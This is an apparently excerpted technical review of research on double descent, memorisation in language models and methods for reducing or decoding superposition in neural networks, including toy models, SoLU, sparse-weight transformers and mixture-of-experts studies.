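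With training sets between these sizes, neither the examples nor the features form a clean shape, and both have low dimensionality. Test loss also peaks in this range. Henighan and colleagues averaged results over four random datasets at each size, so the peak does not come from one unlucky dataset.

The peak is very small. Every input has length 1, so a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of exactly 1. In a replication published with the paper, the loss peaked at about 1.01. The generalising network isn't much better than the one that outputs zeros. Five of 10,000 equally common features account for only 0.05% of an input's squared length on average, so even perfect reconstruction of those five would leave a loss of about 0.9995. The experiment is good evidence that the network switches from storing examples to storing features, but two dimensions leave it very little room to generalise.

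### Why the loss peaks without label noise

The network is trained to reproduce its own input, so there are no wrong labels. Henighan and colleagues attribute the unavoidable error to compression, since two numbers cannot hold 10,000 features. This fits the analysis of linear regression, where the error left by the best available model can be random noise or a regular pattern that the model cannot represent.

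To check whether the peak occurred only with two hidden dimensions, Henighan and colleagues varied both the number of dimensions and the number of examples, and trained four networks at each setting. Adding examples raised the test loss at some settings, and adding dimensions raised it at others. Training was also more consistent when the networks had more than three hidden dimensions. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar effect of data size in other networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs.

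The peak depends heavily on how the networks train. With four hidden dimensions, weaker weight decay made the peak larger, and raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 1 removed it. Longer training also made it larger.

### What the replications found

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the two-dimensional experiment and found the same three regimes. His numbers were quite different:

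| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered middle regime begins | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Generalising features appear | about 5,000 examples | about 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss in between | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences. Henighan and colleagues suspected that some training setting differed and were not very concerned, because they cared about whether the switch happened, not where. That seems reasonable, but a faithful replication produced a loss thousands of times higher, so we can learn almost nothing from the size of the peak.

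Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, used a tenth as many features and made each one ten times as common. He again found double descent and very similar arrangements of features and hidden vectors. Double descent also appeared with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers. The basic pattern is therefore fairly robust, at least in small networks with synthetic data.

### What makes the network switch

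Jermyn also asked what determines how much data a network needs before it learns generalising features. Henighan and colleagues suggested two possibilities. Storing examples might fail once the training set is too large, for instance because weight decay limits the length of the vectors. Or the network might need to see each feature several times, in different combinations, before it can separate that feature from the others.

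Jermyn varied the weight decay, and the switch still happened at the same number of examples. If weight decay caused the switch, stronger weight decay should have made it happen with fewer. He then varied how common the features were. Networks with very different sparsities all switched once the training set contained each feature roughly ten times, which supports the second explanation.

The figure of ten is approximate. Each feature appears in one input in 1,000, so it occurs about five times in the original experiment's 5,000 examples and about 20 times in the 20,000 examples of Jermyn's replication. The results also aligned less closely in networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn warned that this might not be the full explanation.

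Jermyn, Olah and Henighan later reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2023) that the figure's disordered middle regime was a failure of training. The regime had worried them because they couldn't explain it as features stored along directions. When they trained networks with a range of learning rates, memorising solutions had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and the generalising solution had the lowest loss beyond that.

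At 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times. Ten appearances therefore seem to be enough for ordinary training to find generalising features in this network, but far too few to make them the best solution for the training data. The original networks generalised at 5,000 examples because training had failed to find a better way to memorise. The researchers attribute this failure to the very small number of hidden dimensions and expect such failures to be much less common in realistic models. Their argument compares training losses, so it is unclear how much of the peak in test loss would remain with better training.

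The memorising solutions also changed as the training set grew. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the inputs overlap too much for exact memorisation. At 1,000 examples, each input shares an active feature with about ten others, and at 500,000, with about 5,000. The better-trained networks stored clusters of examples with common features instead of single examples. This blurs the distinction between the two kinds of feature, since a direction for a cluster of similar examples represents something they share. Anthropic asked readers to treat these findings like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so they are weaker evidence than the main experiments.

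### Repeated examples

Real training data often contain duplicates, so Jermyn tested the effect of repeating an example in a training set otherwise large enough for the network to generalise. Two or three copies made no difference. In a training set of 30,000, an example with five copies took one of the five places in the pentagon, and the network stored only four generalising features. With more than five such examples, the network memorised five of them and stored no generalising features.

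Jermyn estimated how many copies it takes by comparing how much each option lowers the loss. Let *N* be the number of features, *p* the chance that a feature is active, and *A* its typical strength. Learning one feature helps on the roughly *Tp* examples that contain it, so the benefit is about *ATp*. Memorising an example helps with all of its roughly *Np* active features at once. If the example has *R* copies, the benefit is about *RANp*. Memorising is therefore the better choice when

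*R* > *T*/*N*

The sparsity cancels out. In the tests, the dividing line was close to *R* = 0.4 *T*/*N* for larger training sets, while smaller sets needed more than *T*/*N* copies. Some networks near the line memorised a repeated example and then lost it later in the same run.

These networks are useful examples because they store both ordinary features and hard-coded special cases. Their space is fixed, so a special case can displace a feature that would have helped on new inputs. Repeated text can also damage what language models learn, but the evidence for this comes from different experiments.

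### Why the researchers call their theory naive

Henighan and colleagues propose that a model memorises and overfits when it uses data-point features instead of generalising features. They call this theory naive and expect it to be too simple. They studied an extreme case, in which the training examples were almost perpendicular and equal in length, and do not know whether the idea applies to real models. They expect a memorised example in a real network to also activate some generalising features.

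Chris Olah made a first attempt to look for memorised examples in a less artificial network, one with 512 hidden neurons trained on MNIST. The features of such a network are unknown, but its training examples are not. For each example *i*, with hidden vector **h**ᵢ, he looked for the direction **v** in which it stands out most from the others:

*D*ᵢ\* = max over **v** of (**v** · **h**ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (**v** · **h**ⱼ)²

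A score near 1 means that some direction responds to that example and almost nothing else. Most digits had similar scores, but a few strange-looking ones scored almost 100 times higher. Olah was tempted to think that the network had memorised these, though he called the evidence far from conclusive. Hobbhahn reproduced the scores with small deviations.

The evidence is weak because, as Olah notes, the score is closely related to how unlikely an example would be under a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the activations. An oddly written digit could score highly just because it is odd, even if the network never saw it in training. Scoring unusual digits from outside the training set would help to show whether a high score reflects memorisation or just oddness.

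In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer and colleagues call the division between data-point and generalising features "incorrect" and argue that data-point features often generalise. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, the smallest weights that fit the data are always a weighted sum of the training inputs, yet a model with these weights can predict new data well.

How much stored training examples help with new inputs depends on how similar the two are. In the toy network with 100 training examples, a new input shares an active feature with only about one of them on average, so the stored examples help very little. Real sentences and images have far more in common with each other. A data-point feature in a real network could therefore be quite useful on new inputs, and finding one would not prove that the network is overfitting.

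### A rival account: competing circuits

Research on grokking produced another explanation of double descent. In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but learns to handle new ones only much later in training. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, where the sum starts again from 0 after 112.

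Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises answers and one that computes them. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the computing circuit does not. Weight decay penalises large weights, so above a critical dataset size the network ends up using the computing circuit.

Huang and colleagues found that this critical size is smaller for larger models. A network with a hidden size of 64 reached almost perfect accuracy on new sums after training on 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000. Larger models could also memorise more randomly labelled examples.

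Together, these two trends can produce double descent when training data are scarce. A very small model cannot memorise the whole training set, so it has to generalise a little. A medium-sized model can memorise the whole set, and does so without generalising. For a large model, the critical dataset size is smaller than the amount of available data, so the model generalises. Accuracy on new sums therefore rises, falls and rises again as model size increases. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder task would make this pattern more pronounced, and it was more pronounced when the models had to square the sum.

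Huang and colleagues inferred the circuits from accuracy on new sums and did not examine how the networks store anything. Henighan and colleagues examined the stored vectors but had no good theory of when the switch happens. Both accounts could be right, since a memorising circuit might consist of data-point features in superposition, but they differ on the cause of the switch. Jermyn found that weight decay did not move the switch, which counts against explaining it by the size of the weights, at least in the toy network. This is not strong evidence, because training in that network often missed the best solution.

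Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, put more emphasis on how quickly a network learns different patterns. In their model, a network first learns quick rules of thumb, then patterns that fit only the training examples, and finally patterns that generalise well but take longer to learn. They also showed that grokking can happen as a model gets larger, not just as it trains for longer. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) links grokking and double descent to a growing gap between a model's effective number of parameters on training data and on new data. Neither account needs superposition, so a double descent curve alone is not evidence that a network stores examples in superposition.

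### How often double descent matters in practice

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that double descent and grokking rarely appear in real applications. Developers normally use regularisation (weight decay and other measures that discourage overfitting), and they often stop training early. Suitable regularisation should make double descent disappear, which may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, also limits the finding to models trained without early stopping or regularisation.

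Jeffares and van der Schaar add that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a model's complexity. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) gives an MNIST example in which the second descent begins exactly where the method for setting the starting weights changes. By the paper's measure, the larger networks are less complex, and the double descent disappears.

Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that explaining such a curve for its own sake has little value, although odd cases can still help test broader theories. The criticism applies to the peak that Henighan and colleagues found, which strong weight decay removed. It is a much weaker objection to their finding that a network can store training examples along overlapping directions, because they saw this directly in the hidden vectors of networks trained on small datasets, well before the peak. Researchers can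 look for such directions in a larger network even if its test loss never shows a second descent.

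## Memorisation in real language models, 2022 to 2026

The toy networks represent each training example as one hidden vector, and two examples rarely have anything in common. A language model turns a passage into many activation vectors, one per token, and most passages share words, grammar and facts with millions of others. Researchers also have no list of a language model's features to compare these vectors with. They have therefore mostly studied memorisation indirectly, by measuring the loss, prompting models to reproduce their training text, or altering the weights and seeing what stops working.

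### What repeated text does to a model

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic, including several of the toy-model researchers, tested how much harm memorised text can do. They trained each transformer on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 90% of the tokens were unique text and the other 10% were copies of one small subset, so the model saw a smaller subset more often. The test set contained none of the repeated text.

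A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the repeated subset was 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, repeated 100 times. Its test loss rose almost to that of a model with 340 million parameters. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny one very many times, did little harm. When copies made up 90% of the training tokens, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again during training, a pattern called double descent. At 50%, the rise flattened into a long plateau. The worst damage coincided with memorisation, when the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

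Hernandez and colleagues use rough numbers to explain why training would produce such damage. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, one with 400 million has about 2.2, and fully memorised text has a loss of 0. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data and becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0. Jermyn later calculated a similar trade-off for the toy network, in which a repeated example can displace a generalising feature. A tiny repeated subset does little harm, presumably because memorising it takes up little of the model's capacity, however often it recurs.

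Repeated training data harmed copying far more than general performance. Transformers copy with the help of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it there. This works for any text, so it is a clear case of generalisation. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times. When repeated data made up only 3% of the training data, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied as badly as models a third of their size. Their overall test loss was only as high as that of models with about 15% fewer parameters. Their score for finding the earlier token fell to the level of models with about a third fewer parameters, although one passage of the paper gives the reduction as half.

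The damage is easy to see in models with a single layer. At the last three mentions of the Potters, a model trained on unique text gave the ending "ters" a probability of over 97% after "Pot", while a model trained with 10% repeated text gave it less than 4%.

This is good evidence that memorised text can crowd out a general ability. But Hernandez and colleagues did not examine how the models stored the text, so it may or may not have been in superposition. The experiments also used far more repetition than a careful developer would allow, so double descent may still be rare in practice.

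### How many bits a model can hold

The crowding-out explanation assumes that a model has limited room. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that room in bits, using the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability *p*, a suitable code can store the text in about −log₂ *p* bits. They count as memorised only the bits that the trained model saves beyond a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language:

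mem(*x*) = log₂ max(*p*(*x*), *p*ref(*x*)) − log₂ *p*ref(*x*)

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 20, the trained model has memorised 80 bits of it. A correctly solved sum adds little or nothing to the total, because a good reference model can also predict the answer.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on random strings, so that they could not generalise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits that no model could predict. The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters and were trained on increasingly large sets of these strings. The number of memorised bits rose with dataset size and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings. Storing each weight in 32 bits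 instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The exact figure depends on the set-up. The measurement is a lower bound because training may miss better ways to store the strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter in small transformers. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about two bits.

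At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is so large that this comes to 0.0019 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Suppose that memorising a passage costs two bits per token beyond what general knowledge of the language predicts. The model could then store about 14 billion tokens word for word, which is 0.1% of its training set, if it stored nothing else. That is still over 100,000 novels of 130,000 tokens each. Such a model cannot have memorised most of what it read, but it could have memorised an enormous amount of text. (The calculation extrapolates to a model 400 times larger than any whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured.)

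In the repeated-text experiments, a loss of 2.0 nats per token is about 2.9 bits, so memorising 100 million tokens should take about 290 million bits. A model with 800 million parameters could hold ten times that at 3.6 bits per parameter, yet the model of that size did as badly as one less than half as large. Either models store ordinary text much less efficiently than random strings, or lack of capacity does not fully explain the result.

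### When the data no longer fit

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, after removing duplicates. The models memorised small datasets. As the dataset grew towards a model's capacity, the test loss rose, but once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the loss fell rapidly. One theory they offer is that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, and so generalises.

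In the toy network, Jermyn instead linked the switch to how often each feature had appeared in training. Morris and colleagues found that the switch came later in larger models, which supports the limited-capacity explanation. But adding web text also increases the number of times each pattern appears, and they did not vary the amount of text and the number of appearances separately. Capacity and the number of appearances could both matter in a language model.

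They also found that reproducing a passage does not prove that a model memorised it. As the training set grew, the share of training passages that the models could complete word for word fell, then levelled off at almost exactly the rate for passages outside the training set. In these deduplicated data, the remaining successes came from generalisation. Conversely, a model can retain traces of text that it cannot reproduce. In some cases, training passages could be identified from the loss alone with a score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5, although the model could not complete any of them.

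### What open models can recite

A common test for memorisation gives a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checks whether the model, always choosing the most probable token, produces the next 32 exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies this test to Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and reports that much of the memorisation happens early in training. However, the code samples often contained boilerplate, and the paper questions whether such a strict test gives a robust definition of memorisation.

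Comparing a model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text helps to separate recall from good prediction. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, and the reference model completed 1.2%. The functions that only OLMo-3 completed made up 0.5% of the set. Across all the set-ups, this share was between 0.3% and 1.0%. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, it was up to 50% lower.

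Measured rates of memorisation are low for other text too. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tested a model trained on a large collection of European Portuguese web pages. When the model was given the first half of a document, its continuation matched the original for no more than six words in a row in over 99% of cases.

Averages like these can hide individual works that a model has memorised almost entirely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, may have memorised only about 0.6% of the sequences in Books3, a large collection of books. Yet it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. For sequences covering 54% of the novel, prompting the model with the preceding 50 tokens should produce the next 50 exactly within about four attempts on average. Most of the 200 books in a closer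 comparison had less than 2% coverage, but many had more than 10%.

This unevenness is consistent with the bit count, which leaves room for many whole books but only a tiny fraction of the training set. Repetition probably also contributes, since a famous novel is likely to appear in many copies and quotations. The figures from these tests are not directly comparable because the tests use different text lengths and standards for a match. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still calls distinguishing memorisation from generalisation an important research problem.

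### Separating recitation by curvature

To find where in its weights a model stores memorised text, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, measured how sharply the loss curves upwards when the weights change in different directions. For a single memorised passage, the loss curves sharply in some directions, because a small change there ruins exact recall. These directions differ from passage to passage, so each one has little effect on the average loss over many texts. Directions that matter for many texts affect the loss consistently, so their curvature remains high in the average. Memorised text should therefore depend on the directions that are flatter on average.

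Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, another open model, and recorded the inputs **a** to each MLP weight matrix *W* and the gradients **g** at its output. A standard approximation called K-FAC estimates the curvature from the averages of **aa**ᵀ and **gg**ᵀ. Let **v**ⱼ and **u**ᵢ be the eigenvectors of these two averages, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the data vary along them, and let μⱼ and λᵢ be the corresponding eigenvalues. The weight matrix is then a sum of simple components:

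*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ **u**ᵢ**v**ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = **u**ᵢᵀ*W***v**ⱼ

The curvature for each component is about λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of three late layers.

The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model completed exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune the method, the share fell to 16.1%. A rival method that learns from a list of passages to remove left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8 (lower is better).

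Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Ability | Performance after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original model and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. The edit also harmed recall of rare facts much more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed.

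Arithmetic may suffer because the model has memorised many individual sums, or because exact calculation needs specialised directions that little other text uses. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which. Their method seems to separate widely used parts of the weights from rarely used parts, and memorised text is not the only thing that depends on the rarely used parts. The separation is also a matter of degree, since in one layer the flattest half of the directions responded only 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text.

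The researchers conclude that memorisation is probably highly distributed, and they do not claim to have removed it. Suppressed text tends to come back after further training.

### A correct rule under wrong answers

Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier on data with 10% wrong labels, which it could only learn by memorising them. Before their edit, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label for 82% of the mislabelled images. After the edit, it gave that label for only 3.5% of them and the correct label for 66.5%. The classifier had evidently learned enough to recognise most of these images, but had been giving the memorised labels instead.

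Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a more extreme case in two-layer networks that add numbers modulo 113. They randomly assigned wrong answers to up to 80% of the training sums. Networks that learn modular addition tend to develop weights that rise and fall in regular waves across the 113 possible numbers, so Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights and deleted the others. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network solved new sums almost perfectly. The deleted frequencies, used on their own, mostly reproduced the wrong training answers.

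They then tried to separate the rule from the exceptions without assuming that the rule is periodic. They ranked the neurons and kept the most important ones. This helped much less, because the rule is spread across neurons that also help to store the exceptions. Selecting neurons and then filtering also worked less well than filtering the whole network.

The result shows how misleading neurons can be as units of analysis, but it does not demonstrate superposition. The researchers could separate the rule from the exceptions once they chose the right axes, as they could if the features were merely rotated, and Liu and Lu did not test whether the network stored more features than it has dimensions. Mathematicians already know the form of a good solution for modular addition, but nobody has a comparable guide to where a language model stores information about English prose.

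### Giving memorised text its own neurons

Memorised text is hardest to remove after training when it resembles the rest of the training data. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) describes models trained on simple children's stories, with 100 of the stories repeated 128 times each. In a second version, the researchers attached random tokens to the repeated stories. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the memorisation and switched them off. One method of finding these neurons worked very well for the random tokens but poorly for the ordinary stories, where it also did more damage to general performance.

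A model can recite an ordinary story largely with the features it uses for all stories, so little in the model may be specific to that story. Ghosal and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent does not settle on a solution that keeps memorised text in separate features, because it favours solutions with small weights, which reuse the general features.

The obvious remedy, letting repeated text update only a reserved set of neurons, failed for two reasons. The rest of the network learned more slowly because it could no longer learn from the repeated text. It also came to rely on the reserved neurons, which were active while it trained, so removing them still harmed performance.

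Memorisation sinks are a less rigid version of the same idea. In the small experiments, 70% of the MLP neurons were active and updated on all training text. The other 30% formed a pool, and each passage had an identifier that always switched on the same part of it. In ordinary training, a model partly forgets a repeated passage while it trains on others and then relearns it, which can spread the passage through the whole network. The neurons in the pool are off for most other passages, so training on those passages changes them less, and they gradually take over the memorising. After training, the developer removes the whole pool.

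Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models did about as well on new text as those trained normally. This is promising, but much of the memorised text evidently remained in the shared neurons. The method also relies on identifiers that show which passages are copies of one another. It tolerated errors in 10% of these identifiers but worked much less well at 50%. Nobody has yet tested it against determined attempts to extract the text.

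The pool contains far fewer neurons than passages, so each passage's combination of neurons overlaps with those of other passages. The toy networks stored examples in a similar way, but here the researchers imposed the arrangement.

### Whether large models have data-point features

As of late 2026, no one appears to have reported a data-point feature in a large language model. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because the studies above examined outputs, losses and weights, and did not search the activation vectors for a direction that represents one particular passage.

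It is also unclear what such a direction would look like. It might be a signal that stays active throughout a passage and identifies it, much like a training example's vector in the toy network. A model could also store the passage as a chain of small associations, each predicting the next token from the previous few, with no direction for the whole passage. Attention also seems to matter, since *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads suppresses verbatim recall in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. A good search would take passages that an open model can recite and look for directions that respond to them but not to similar passages absent from its training data.

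If memorised passages are stored in superposition, deleting one would disturb everything stored in overlapping directions, which would help explain why deletion does so much collateral damage. But if the model recalls passages using general features that it also needs for other text, deletion would cause similar damage even without superposition. No experiment has yet measured how much each contributes.

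## Two remedies: training networks with less superposition, and decoding it afterwards

To deal with overlapping features, researchers can either try to train a network whose features overlap less, so that its neurons can be read directly, or train a network as usual and work out the overlapping directions afterwards. Anthropic's 2022 paper "Toy Models of Superposition" described both options and, as Bricken and colleagues recall, a hybrid of the two.

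Training without superposition is easy in a toy network. A penalty on the size of the hidden activations removes the superposition, but the loss goes up because the network drops some features. If a language model stores many more features than it has neurons, a version without superposition would need many more neurons to do equally well. Decoding the superposition after training doesn't affect the model's performance, but it requires finding an unknown number of feature directions in a very large network.

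### SoLU: making neurons compete

Anthropic had already tried the first option a few months before the toy models. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues changed the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. The usual function acts on each neuron separately, whereas theirs makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(**x**) = **x** × softmax(**x**)

The softmax turns the neurons' values into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest values. The network then multiplies each neuron's value by its weight. The input (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so the large values suppress the small ones. A feature with a neuron to itself, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour features that line up with single neurons.

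On its own, SoLU made neurons seem much easier to read, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. When Elhage and colleagues added a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, SoLU models of up to about 50 billion parameters did as well as ordinary ones.

The blinded test of readability described earlier covered 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from each matching ordinary model. The researchers counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons in the SoLU models were interpretable, compared with about 35% in the ordinary ones. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the shares were 42% and 33%, or about 25 neurons compared with 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

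SoLU was especially useful in the early layers. For example, the researchers found separate neurons there for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

But the LayerNorm partly undoes the competition. It divides a vector by its own spread, which restores the size of a vector that SoLU has made ten times smaller. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore survive as a pattern of small activations and still have its full effect on the next layer. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Many more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The difference was striking, though he sorted the examples informally and not blind.

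Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read and probably makes others harder to find. They also took the result as moderate evidence for superposition, since performance recovered once the LayerNorm let the network spread features over neurons again. This evidence is circumstantial, because they had originally added the LayerNorm to help with training, and it may have improved performance that way too. They later became more pessimistic about their readability test, because a neuron with one clear meaning at its strongest activations can have several others at weaker ones.

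### Why Anthropic gave up on sparse activations

After studying toy models, Anthropic's researchers trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but many of the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues use a small example to explain why.

Suppose every text has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess between three tokens in the rest, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Minimising the loss therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features.

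The preference comes from the loss used to train language models, which depends on the probability the model gives the correct token. Under squared error, both options in this example have a loss of 0.5, so training would not favour either. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a language model in which every neuron has one meaning, and turned to decoding.

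### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the first option but mainly restricted the weights. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many coordinates.

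They measured how simple the resulting models were on 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons, attention channels and connections) that could still do it when every other part of the model was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code. Freezing only the parts in a circuit severely reduced performance on its task, so the models needed these parts.

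The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark.

Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and uses a high average as a sign that the list is nested. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should lower the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an error is much better evidence for an explanation than finding a plausible label for a neuron.

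These models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Keeping them readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights is still a challenge. The researchers also chose simple-looking circuits to explain in full, and each took about a day of work.

Some polysemanticity remained. In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that their models were too narrow. They allowed only one in four activations to be nonzero, and found that a much stricter limit worsened the trade-off between ability and readability, which fits Anthropic's earlier experience.

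A weight-sparse model might still help to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match an ordinary model they had already trained, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A test on another task had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with four layers, so the results are preliminary.

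*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

### More neurons for the same number of weights

Another way to reduce sharing is to give a network more neurons without giving it more weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) take a partly trained network and split each neuron into two or four. Each new neuron keeps the old weights for its own share of the inputs and loses the rest. Splitting also duplicates the output weights, so they delete the smallest weights until the network has its original number, then continue training.

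They tested this on a logical task with known features. The inputs are 32 true-or-false variables in eight groups of four, and the answer is "yes" if all four variables in at least one group are true. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. After splitting each neuron in two, with the variables in each group kept together, it reached 99.4%. Splitting the inputs at random gave 88.7%.

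Random splitting helps because two groups can only interfere within a neuron that receives the variables of both. If each new neuron receives a random half of the inputs, the chance that it receives all eight variables of two particular groups is about 1 in 2⁸. Splitting doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of such collisions falls by a factor of about 128. But a neuron often receives only part of a group, which may be why keeping the groups together works better.

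The same method improved image classifiers, most of all those with few neurons for the number of things they had to distinguish. On one set of images, splitting the neurons of a small classifier into four worked as well as giving it 20% more weights. On those images, random splits did about as well as splits based on the network's apparent features, which suggests that the researchers had not found its true features.

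Kong and colleagues give good evidence that interference hurts accuracy. Accuracy was generally lower in a control that had the same numbers of neurons and weights but shared inputs between the new neurons. They have not tried the method on transformers, and reducing interference doesn't guarantee that a person can understand what the neurons represent.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many current language models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide their MLP layers into blocks called experts and use a small component called a router to send each token to a few of them. Such a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) therefore predicted that it would have less superposition. A neuron for German words uses no computation on French text if its expert is switched off, so there is less reason for it to represent anything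 else.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this in toy networks. Each expert was a small version of the ReLU output model, and the networks had to reproduce 100 features using 20 dimensions in total. The ordinary network stored the most features per dimension. Dividing the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts lowered this number at each step, towards one. The sharp jumps between storing a feature alone and storing it in superposition also disappeared in smaller networks with several experts.

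The ordinary network had a slightly lower loss, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The comparison somewhat favoured the ordinary network, because it used all 20 dimensions on every input while the networks with experts used only four or five.

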